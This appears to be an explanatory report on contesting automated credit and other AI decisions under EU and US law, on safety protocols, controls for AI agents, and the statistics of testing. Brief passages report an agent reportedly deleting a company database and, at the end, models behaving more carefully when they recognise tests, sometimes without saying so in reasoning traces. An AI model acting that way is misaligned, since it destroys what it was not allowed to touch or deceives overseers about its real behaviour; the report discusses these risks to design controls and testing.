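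The agency also cannot withhold everything by invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK can see. A judge might therefore see a bank's formula that the applicant never sees. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still has to decide CK's dispute, but the interpretation binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

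Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. They can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and, in the wording Brandes quotes, "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The decision need not be fully automated, so the right would cover a loan applicant even if a loan officer considered her case carefully. The right applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. A patient could invoke it over emergency triage, but not over ordinary scan-reading software.

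It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended *Article 113* applies that delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until then, an applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

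### The reasons a US lender must give

Under the regulation for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an applicant must either send her a statement of the specific, principal reasons or offer to send one on request. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the official commentary allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how or why it counted against her.

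For scoring systems, the commentary allows a lender to choose the reasons in more than one way. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her payment record and 20 for her time in the job. People who only just passed average 25 and 30, so her payment record is the bigger shortfall, at 15 points against 10. All applicants average 18 and 32, so by that method her time in the job is the bigger shortfall, at 12 points against 8. The two methods put different reasons first because they compare her with different groups, just as SHAP values change with the comparison group.

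In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its AI model is too complex to explain. A 2023 circular warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it is not the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that a circular still stands before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and its regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

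However, the Act does not require the lender to reconsider. An applicant can dispute errors in her credit report under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But Stewart (2026) notes in *Beyond Explanation* that the applicant cannot test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the lender's decision.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but the kind it is prepared to accept is best suited to recourse. The Court's defenders could answer that an applicant can combine an explanation with common sense. If the explanation shows that the model would have rated her more favourably had she asked for a larger loan, she has reason to suspect a fault.

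Freiesleben and colleagues examine this argument for three explanation methods. Even when common sense is right, they prove, a conflict with it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case:

| Explanation | What she reasonably expects | What she finds | What this proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Nearly identical people get the same decision | €20 more a month would have got her the loan | The model decides wrongly about her or about someone like her |
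| LIME | A larger loan is never safer | Her estimated risk falls as the loan grows | Some risk estimate nearby is wrong, if LIME's line fits well enough |
| Anchor | Spending under 40% of income on debts is enough for approval | The model refuses nearly everyone like her with a short time in the job | Some decision nearby is wrong, if enough people meet both conditions |

Their counterexample for counterfactuals works roughly like this. A lender requires a 50% chance of repayment. An applicant's true chance is 20%, and the model refuses her, but it would approve a very similar person whose true chance is 26%. She can rightly object that the two should get the same decision. But the mistake is the other person's approval, and a lender that applied its 50% rule consistently would refuse them both.

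Common sense can also be wrong about which applicants should be treated alike. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may submit almost identical applications, but a lender has a good legal reason to treat them differently. Most models make some errors, so finding an error in a similar case does little to show that this refusal was wrong.

### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Most disputes never reach a court, so Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is an error in the data. Suppose the applicant proves that one of her two late payments belongs to someone else, and the model's estimate falls from 14% to 9% once the bank corrects it. That is below the cut-off, so the bank can now defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. If the estimate falls only to 11%, it is still above the cut-off and the correction is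 not enough. To find out whether an error changes the result, she needs to see her data and have the bank rerun the model on the corrected data.

A decision can also be wrong because the model lacks a relevant fact. A student flagged for cheating by software might have earlier drafts and a version history, and the applicant might have just signed a permanent contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions use it optimally. Real models do not meet that condition, and the bank's model has no input for a new contract. The applicant therefore has to persuade a person that the contract makes her a safer borrower.

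Their remaining proposal uses the fact that many different models fit past loans about equally well. Suppose the software firm trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying details such as the random seed, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

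That 35 of the 100 models would have approved her is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it does not mean there is a 35% chance that this refusal was wrong. If she is too risky, those 35 models are wrong and the bank's model is right. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be wrong because they used the same misfiled payment.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to most of this, since it lets them express their own view and requires organisations to correct inaccurate data. They call this reading arguable. The Court of Justice did not require test runs or a comparison of models in CK's case, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that providing them could be costly and expose company secrets. They reply that an organisation that cannot support a proper challenge perhaps should not automate the decision.

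### What a counterfactual can still do

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, partly because it only requires an explanation to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. That takes less evidence than reversing the decision.

It also covers discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, that may be enough for him to demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have got him the interview. His complaint is that the employer let race decide the outcome, so it doesn't matter how accurate the model is.

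But such a counterfactual is hard to obtain. Software that searches for useful advice leaves out race because nobody can change it, and an employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose has no incentive to pick this one. A model might also favour white men even when changing only an applicant's race or only their sex makes no difference. Detecting this requires changing characteristics in combination. With one alternative for each characteristic, checking every combination takes 7 tests for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

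The fictional bank's model does not use race or sex, so nobody can run this test on it. The model can still discriminate indirectly, for instance if career breaks shorten women's "years in the job". As with Rudin's rule list, finding such discrimination requires a comparison between groups.

A counterfactual can also show someone which fact to mention that the model didn't consider. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation says that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The explanation gives him a good argument against the prediction if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

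The paper therefore recommends letting people choose which changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the law. The number of tests would need a limit, because someone who ran enough could copy the model or infer private information. Freiesleben and colleagues also want to let people test a limited set of inputs, so the two papers disagree more about the value of an ordinary explanation than about what an applicant should get.

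### What else a challenge needs

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes with a result, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people who did not won 1 of 11. When people had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they won.

These figures do not show that access to evidence helps people win, because lawyers prefer cases they can prove and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain disclosure. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for someone with a strong case. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, giving both 11 and 13 as the number of resolved cases without access. Evidence did not help in six cases against online platforms, because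 US law shielded the platforms from liability.

In these disputes, people used the evidence to check the data, compare their treatment with other people's, and test the system with different inputs. In one US case, the employment discrimination regulator had hiring results for many applicants and could show that a tutoring company's software filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000. By contrast, a Wisconsin defendant named Loomis could not check how COMPAS had weighted his answers or compare his score with those of similar defendants, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS.

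Comparable cases would help the loan applicant challenge how loan officers used the model's score. If officers overruled the same 14% score for other people, she can ask why they did not do so for her. Finding someone with the same data and score would prove nothing about the bank's model, because it gives identical applications identical scores. The other applicants' files contain personal data, so in the EU a court or data protection authority may have to examine them on her behalf.

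Stewart proposes that anyone who is refused should be able to test the version of the model that made the decision, up to 50 times. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. A company could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart also wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

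None of this works if the bank has replaced the model and kept only the refusal letter. Brandes argues that a challenge needs a target and a route. The target could be the data, the rule, how someone applied it, or the decision-maker's authority. The loan applicant's record should therefore include the five input values and their sources, the model version, the 14% estimate, the 10% cut-off and who approved it, and the loan officer's name and reasons. It should also state where she can appeal and on what grounds.

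The bank should make this record when it decides, because nobody can later tell an honest reconstruction from an excuse. US courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which may elaborate on their original reasons but not add new ones. Records of this quality seem to be rare. Brandes examined 25 platform statements, and the free text in only 2 of them addressed why the matter needed a decision, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to challenge it. However, these were entries in a public database, and the platforms may have told users separately how to appeal.

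Finally, the applicant needs a reviewer who can change the result. Stewart warns of appeals with no published criteria and of successful challenges that lead to no correction, such as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. Suppose the bank removes the misfiled payment and her estimated risk falls to 11%, which is still above the cut-off. She also sends in her new permanent contract. A reviewer who can only rerun the model has to refuse her again, so she needs one who can also weigh the contract and approve a loan above the cut-off.

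## What do safety protocols for critical applications involve?

The bank can properly reconsider its decision to refuse the applicant only if it kept her data, knows which version of the model scored her, and has authorised someone to overrule the model. A safety protocol puts these arrangements in place before a case goes wrong. For a purchased model, the protocol starts when the bank is considering the purchase and continues for some time after the bank stops using the model.

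### The rules and how binding they are

Several sets of rules describe much the same steps, but their legal force differs greatly:

| Rules | Who they apply to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance, since April 2026 |
| Guideline E-23 | Banks and insurers under Canadian federal supervision | A regulator's expectations, from 1 May 2027 |
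| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Makers of health software, and the NHS organisations in England that use it | Mandatory standards |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary |

Three US bank regulators jointly issued SR 26-2 to replace their 2011 guidance. The regulator of national banks announced it in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. The bank's 400-tree model and a scorecard whose points come from data both qualify, but a fixed rule such as "refuse anyone under 18" does not. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors will not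 criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), goes into more detail. It covers a model's whole life cycle and applies to every institution OSFI supervises, in proportion to the institution's size and risks. When firms complained that the definition of a model was too broad, OSFI replied that the breadth was deliberate. The definition includes machine learning, and the guideline discusses systems that make decisions autonomously, so a Canadian bank has little reason to think its AI agents are exempt.

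Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems, mostly for the provider to meet, and Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both sets of rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as medical devices.

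Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, and if one unit is sold in time, every later unit of the same type is exempt too. If the software firm sells its scoring model to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Firms will probably argue about whether retraining the same kind of trees on newer loans is a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

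The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI takes machinery out of the AI Act's main product rules and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) nevertheless lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component, so software that only saves energy in a pumping station no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger people.

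England has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses it. Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer (a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Both standards predate today's language models but apply to health IT generally, so a tool that summarises patient notes needs a hazard log too.

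The NIST framework groups the work into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility, "map" means describing the use and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing, and "manage" means acting on the results. No regulator checks whether organisations follow it. It is most useful where no binding rules apply, such as at a US bank whose AI agents fall outside SR 26-2.

### The steps for a loan model

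| Step | Failure it addresses | Record it leaves | Role for explanation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk rating | The bank forgets a model or checks it too lightly | Entry with owner, version and rating | None |
| Intended use and possible harms | Staff use the score for something nobody tested | Statement of purpose and list of hazards | A global explanation can suggest hazards |
| Data checks | Past loans contain errors or differ from today's applications | Sources, checks and known gaps | An oddly important input can point to bad data |
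| Independent validation | Developers overlook or excuse their own mistakes | Validation report and approval | One way to assess the model's logic |
| Limits and fallback | The model receives cases it cannot handle, or stops working | Approved limits and results of a fallback drill | None |
| Human oversight | A wrong score takes effect unchallenged | Names of reviewers, overrides and reasons | Helping staff interpret a score |
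| Logging and monitoring | Performance falls and nobody notices | Logs, alerts and responses | A change in attributions can prompt an investigation |
| Incident response | Harm continues, or happens again | Timeline, people affected and repairs | Suggesting a cause, which a test must confirm |
| Change control | An update breaks something that worked | Version history and comparison of versions | Comparing what each version relies on |
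| Retirement | Other systems still use the score, or evidence disappears | Retirement notice and archived model | Reproducing old explanations |

### Inventory, purpose and possible harms

Banks cannot check models they have lost track of, so OSFI expects institutions to survey themselves regularly for models in use. A survey might find, for example, that one branch has copied default estimates into a spreadsheet and is using them to set overdraft limits. The institution's inventory should record each model's description, owner, developer, origin and risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, it should also record the version, the data sources, the other systems the model depends on, its approved uses and limitations, and the dates of the last and next reviews.

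The risk rating decides how thorough the later steps must be. OSFI wants it to reflect inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so a bank can't give a dangerous model a low rating by promising to monitor it closely. The Federal Reserve also looks at how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. If the fictional bank's 50,000 applicants ask for €15,000 on average, its model influences decisions about €750 million a year, so it should get a high risk rating. The bank should also look for risks that several models share. If its fraud, lending and debt-collection models all use the same record of late payments, one faulty data feed will affect all three.

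Both regulators define model risk mainly as a danger to the institution. A model that wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers costs the bank only the profit on 500 loans, so a purely financial rating of its risk might be low even though the mistake seriously harms the borrowers. However, OSFI lists effects on customers among the factors to consider, and the AI Act directly addresses health, safety and fundamental rights.

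Next the bank writes down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to look for risks in that intended use and in misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as using the model for the overdraft limits. The provider must first remove or reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

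To avoid attributing somebody else's late payments to an applicant, the software firm could first match credit records by date of birth as well as name. It could then require staff to confirm any match still in doubt, and warn the bank about the problem in the instructions. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit, and the provider makes that judgement first. The duty also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the firm's risk file will not include problems such as the bank ignoring complaints from refused applicants.

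The article also requires the provider to choose its measures and thresholds before testing. Otherwise, a provider that hoped for an AUC of 0.85 but got 0.81 could set the threshold at 0.80 after the test and pass.

Hazard logs in English hospitals work similarly. For each hazard, the team records the cause, the possible effect on a patient, and how severe and likely that effect is. It then lists the controls it will use and rates the hazard again with them in place. The manufacturer of scan-reading software might list a missed tumour after a change in image contrast. The hospital needs its own log because the manufacturer can't know, for example, that only one radiologist works there at night.

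### Data checks and independent validation

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and the people the system is for, so a model trained on loans in one country may need new data in another. Providers must also identify gaps in the data. The bank's past loans, for example, include nobody the bank refused.

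OSFI recommends routine checks for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies. These checks would probably have caught the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data but missed one applicant's misfiled late payment, because two late payments in two years is an ordinary value. To find errors like that, the bank has to compare a sample of files with the original documents.

The bank doesn't record ethnicity, so it can't check for bias by comparing the model's errors between ethnic groups. The Digital Omnibus lets both providers and deployers process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including artificial data, would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but the new permission doesn't require deployers to look for it.

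People who did not build the model then validate it. According to the Federal Reserve, they assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. Suppose the bank finds 2,000 old loans to which the model would have given an average risk of 9%. About 180 of the borrowers should have defaulted, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 25. If 260 defaulted, the model underestimates the risk of people just below the cut-off. The validators should use loans from a later period than the training data, because the bank will use the model on future applicants.

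Assessing the design is harder, since no economic theory explains a model made of 400 trees. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. OSFI gives interpretability more weight. It expects institutions to set explainability requirements that vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, and it lists checking those requirements as a possible task for reviewers.

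Since SHAP values depend on the comparison group, a second model may suit the bank better. The validators could train an explainable boosting machine on the same loans and run both models on 5,000 past applications. If the models disagree about 200 applicants, the validators can read those 200 files and use the explainable model's curves to help them see what the bank's tree model treats differently.

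The bank bought its model, so the vendor may keep the code and training data secret. Under the Federal Reserve's principles, the bank is still expected to understand the vendor's design, data and performance. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 13* will give it some help by requiring the instructions for use to include the accuracy the provider measured, circumstances that could lower it and, when appropriate, results for particular groups of people. The provider must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, links explanation techniques to these duties. But Article 13 doesn't require any particular technique, so a provider may be able to comply with clear instructions and a readable score.

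The validators' report goes to someone with the power to approve the model. Under E-23, that person may approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls or a stated justification. The US guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank gives more attention to the model's limits and sets suitable controls. In both cases the written reasons matter because a later reviewer can use them to see who accepted the risk and what that person knew.

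### Limits, a fallback and people who can stop the system

If the training data contain few loans above €30,000, the bank can restrict the model to smaller ones and send the rest to a loan officer. The software should enforce this limit, since staff under pressure may forget it.

The bank also needs a way to decide applications when the model is unavailable or has started to fail. OSFI expects a contingency plan, and the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A plan to "process applications manually" can easily be unrealistic. With 50,000 applications and 250 working days a year, the bank receives 200 a day. At 20 minutes each, these would occupy nearly ten loan officers for seven hours. If only five are free, almost 100 applications a day will go unanswered. The bank could discover this in a one-day drill and then keep an older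 scorecard ready for simple cases.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret and override its output, and halt it "in a safe state". These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too readily. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help them.

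The safe state depends on what the AI is used for. When the bank stops its model, applications wait in a queue. When a waterworks stops the AI that controls its pumps, the pumps still have to run, perhaps at a fixed pressure, so the engineers have to build that mode in advance.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and to support them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what she may decide, what should make her intervene and whom she calls next, along with a record of what happened when the system went wrong. At the bank, a loan officer might have the authority to overrule individual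 scores, while the head of lending could switch off the model.

Reviewers accepted many wrong outputs in the experiments on human review, so the bank shouldn't rely on this step to catch most errors. Still, the override rate is useful data. OSFI lists excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model. If officers overrule 2% of scores in spring and 15% in autumn, the model, the applicants or the officers have changed. If they overrule none of 10,000 scores, either the model is excellent or the officers aren't checking properly.

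### Logs, monitoring and unusual inputs

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. The bank's logs should at least cover what it needs to answer a challenge to a refusal, such as the inputs and the model version.

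Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for credit scoring, because a bank that deleted its logs before borrowers defaulted could not compare its scores with the results. The Act lets banks keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires. It also treats a bank that follows financial rules on internal governance as having met its monitoring duty.

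The bank can monitor some things sooner than others. It can check inputs and scores the same day, and missed first payments after a month or two, but the defaults themselves come much later. In the meantime, it can measure distribution shift with the population stability index, a common tool in credit scoring. The bank divides an input into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now, a, with the share in the original data, e:

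index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose each of four income bands originally held 25% of applicants, and the shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from the lowest income to the highest. The index is about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so the validators should look into this. The index measures how much the applicants have changed, not whether the model now makes more mistakes. If a recession makes people with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, the index can miss the change because the inputs look the same, even though the scores are now wrong.

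A single unusual application needs a different check. Suppose a clerk enters the applicant's yearly income of €31,200 as her monthly income. Decision trees give the same answer for every value above their highest cut-off point, so the model treats her as an ordinary high earner and returns a low risk score that looks normal. The software therefore has to check that each input is within a plausible range before the model runs, and send any application with a value outside that range to a person.

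Some applications are unusual only in their combination of values. An income of €900 and a loan of €28,000 may each fall within the normal range, although no past applicant had both. To catch these cases, the software can put the inputs on a common scale and measure the distance to, say, the 20 most similar past applicants. If the distance is greater than for 99% of past applicants, the case goes to a loan officer. With 50,000 applications a year, that would produce about 500 alerts even if the mix of applicants had not changed. A higher threshold would reduce the work but let more unusual cases through.

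The images an AI reads can change after training. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which may present images differently from the machine that produced the training data. A radiologist may not notice the difference. A simple precaution is to log the scanner's model and software version with every image, and to stop the AI from reading images from an unfamiliar version until the hospital has tested the AI on some of them.

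A model can also change the data its successor learns from. The bank lends only to people below 10%, so next year's training data will again contain almost no one above it. Article 15 requires providers to deal with such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The bank's model learns only when the firm retrains it, so that rule may not apply.

To find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 200 applicants with an estimated default risk of 12%, about 24 should default. If only 10 do, the model overestimates the risk for such people. This costs money, but there are few other ways to find out.

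### Incidents, changes and retirement

Suppose a comparison website starts sending household income instead of personal income, and the bank discovers this after 12 working days. If 60 applications a day come from the website, 720 people may have the wrong score. The bank first stops the feed, then uses its logs to find and correct the 720 applications, reruns them and contacts everyone whose result changes. Without logs, it could only guess which applicants were affected. SHAP values may show that income suddenly became more important, but the bank confirms the cause by rerunning the corrected applications.

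Under Article 26, if a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. If a serious incident has already happened, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The bank should decide in advance who is responsible for these decisions, because the person who discovers the fault may be a clerk with no authority to switch the system off.

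Every repair can introduce new faults. OSFI expects a review after changes to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting parts, after significant changes in data, and when monitoring finds a breach. Before switching to a retrained model, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 applications. The two versions may be equally accurate overall and still reach different decisions about 300 people. The validators should read some of those 300 files, because the overall accuracy figures don't show these differences.

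The cut-off needs change control too. Lowering it from 10% to 8% changes none of the 400 trees, but everyone who scores between those values is then refused.

When the bank retires the model, OSFI expects it to warn everyone who uses the output, keep the model and its documentation for a set period, and watch for effects on other systems. Debt collectors, for example, might still use an old default estimate to decide whom to call first. Keeping the model lets the bank use it as a fallback and answer people who challenge an old refusal, provided it also keeps the surrounding software. Without the code that prepared the inputs, the bank may be unable to reproduce the applicant's 14%.

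### When the system is an agent

Suppose the bank also sets up an agent that runs on another company's language model. The agent collects missing documents, writes to applicants and updates their files. All the steps above still apply, but the bank now has to control the system's actions as well as its predictions, and it knows much less about how the system works.

US banks have little official guidance on agentic AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises the new guidance for leaving banks to work out how to handle it themselves. In April, the regulators announced that they would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The guidance excludes agents, but this does not exempt them from oversight. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the regulators say they expect a bank's general risk management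 to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance's scope.

Under the AI Act, whether the agent is high-risk depends on its task. An agent that only asks for missing payslips does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. If the bank lets it judge from the documents who is likely to repay, the bank has probably built a high-risk system and become its provider, with the duties in Articles 9 to 15 as well as those in Article 26.

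The most reliable control is to restrict what the agent can do. An instruction such as "never delete a record" is only text the model takes into account, so the model may still delete one. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete, any delete command will fail. The bank could let the agent read only the application it is working on, add documents to it and draft letters, but lock the late-payment and income fields.

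Rate limits reduce the damage from mistakes that the permissions still allow. If the agent can change at most 20 files an hour and staff notice a fault within two hours, it can damage at most 40 files. Preventive controls matter more for agents than for loan scores because an agent can do damage before anyone can stop it, as Cursor reportedly did with the company database. The bank also needs backups that the agent's account cannot change or delete.

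Permitted actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a refusal letter, should wait for a person's approval. If every action needed approval, and the agent took five actions for each of 200 applications a day, a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours a day and would probably pay less and less attention. If only 60 of those actions are hard to undo, approving just those takes half an hour. The bank can reduce the number of approvals further by making more actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days.

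The person approving an action should see the action itself, such as the exact letter and its recipient or the old and new values in a file, because the agent's summary or reasoning trace could leave out a detail or get it wrong. The approval should cover only that action, so the agent needs new approval if it then edits the letter.

The language model can change even when the bank does nothing, because its provider releases a new version or withdraws the old one. E-23 includes version updates of outside components among the things to monitor. Where the provider allows it, the bank should keep using the same version until it has tested the next one. It might test each version on 300 past applications for which its staff have agreed on the right actions, running each application five times because the agent's behaviour varies. If the old version is right in 1,470 of the 1,500 runs (98%) and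 the new one in 1,410 (94%), the new version could be failing every time on 12 joint applications that the old one handled correctly. The bank should also repeat the test when it changes its instructions to the agent or gives the agent a new tool.

Testing the whole task matters because the bank cannot examine the model's design as it might examine a scorecard. The model's supplier knows far more than the bank about the model's training, internal tests and past incidents. If the bank's agent is a high-risk system, the Digital Omnibus requires the bank and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

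When a company turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the bank should read the terms before it builds anything. If the supplier won't give notice of updates or share known failures, the bank can still limit the agent to drafting letters that staff check and send.

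## What can testing, certification and safety cases establish?

A bank or hospital can follow every step of a safety protocol and still not know how often its AI will fail. To find out, someone has to test the system on real cases and count the failures. That count supports a claim about future cases only under certain conditions, which are easy to violate.

### How many test cases a claim needs

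Suppose a hospital tests its scan-reading software on n scans, drawn independently and at random from the kind it will read in future, and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3 ÷ n, by the same calculation that gave the bank's validators a bound of 0.3% from 1,000 applications. After 3,000 scans without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the software fails less than about once in 1,000 scans. To claim less than one failure in a million at the same confidence, it would need about 3 million scans without a failure.

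If a radiologist takes five minutes to check each result, 3,000 scans take 250 hours and three million take 250,000 hours, about 140 years of full-time work. A claim about missed tumours needs even more scans, because only scans with a tumour can test it. If one scan in 100 contains a tumour, a hospital has to go through 300,000 scans to find 3,000 with a tumour.

A few failures don't rule out a claim, but they make it more expensive:

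| Failures found | Cases needed to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The hospital has to fix the number of scans in advance, because if it keeps adding scans until the result looks good enough, its confidence is lower than 95%. Choosing between products causes a similar problem. A product that fails once in 1,000 scans has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 without a failure. If the hospital tries 20 such products, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, so it should test the product it chooses again on new scans.

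### What breaks the calculation

Cases are often not independent. The 3,000 scans might come from only 300 patients, with ten scans each. If the software reads either all of a patient's scans correctly or none of them, the hospital really has 300 cases, and its bound is 1 in 100. For situations in between, statisticians use an approximate formula:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

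Here m is the number of scans per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 scans provide as much information as about 545 independent scans, which gives a bound of about 1 in 180.

Distribution shift can do more harm. If the hospital buys a new scanner that will take 10% of its future scans, and none of the test scans came from it, the old bound holds only for the old scanners. The software could fail on every scan from the new one, which would raise the overall failure rate to slightly more than 10%. A heatmap might reveal the problem if the network reacted to a mark that the new scanner prints in a corner, but if the new images differ only in contrast, the heatmap may look normal even when the diagnosis is wrong. Testing the software on 300 scans from the new scanner is more reliable, and no failures would give a bound of 1% for that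 scanner.

An update also invalidates a bound, because the hospital tested the earlier version of the software. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice, whereas aircraft software stays fixed after certification.

If the hospital can still run the old version, it can save some work by running both versions on 3,000 new scans and comparing their results, without asking anyone to check them. If the two versions agree on every scan, the hospital can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than 1 in 1,000. The new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two differ, so adding the two bounds puts its failure rate below about 2 in 1,000. The hospital can be at least 90% confident in this combined claim, rather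 than 95%, because both bounds have to hold.

Language models may behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, even 3 million tests without a failure won't establish how often it fails in practice. Reasoning traces help only partly, because a model may recognise the test without mentioning it in the trace.

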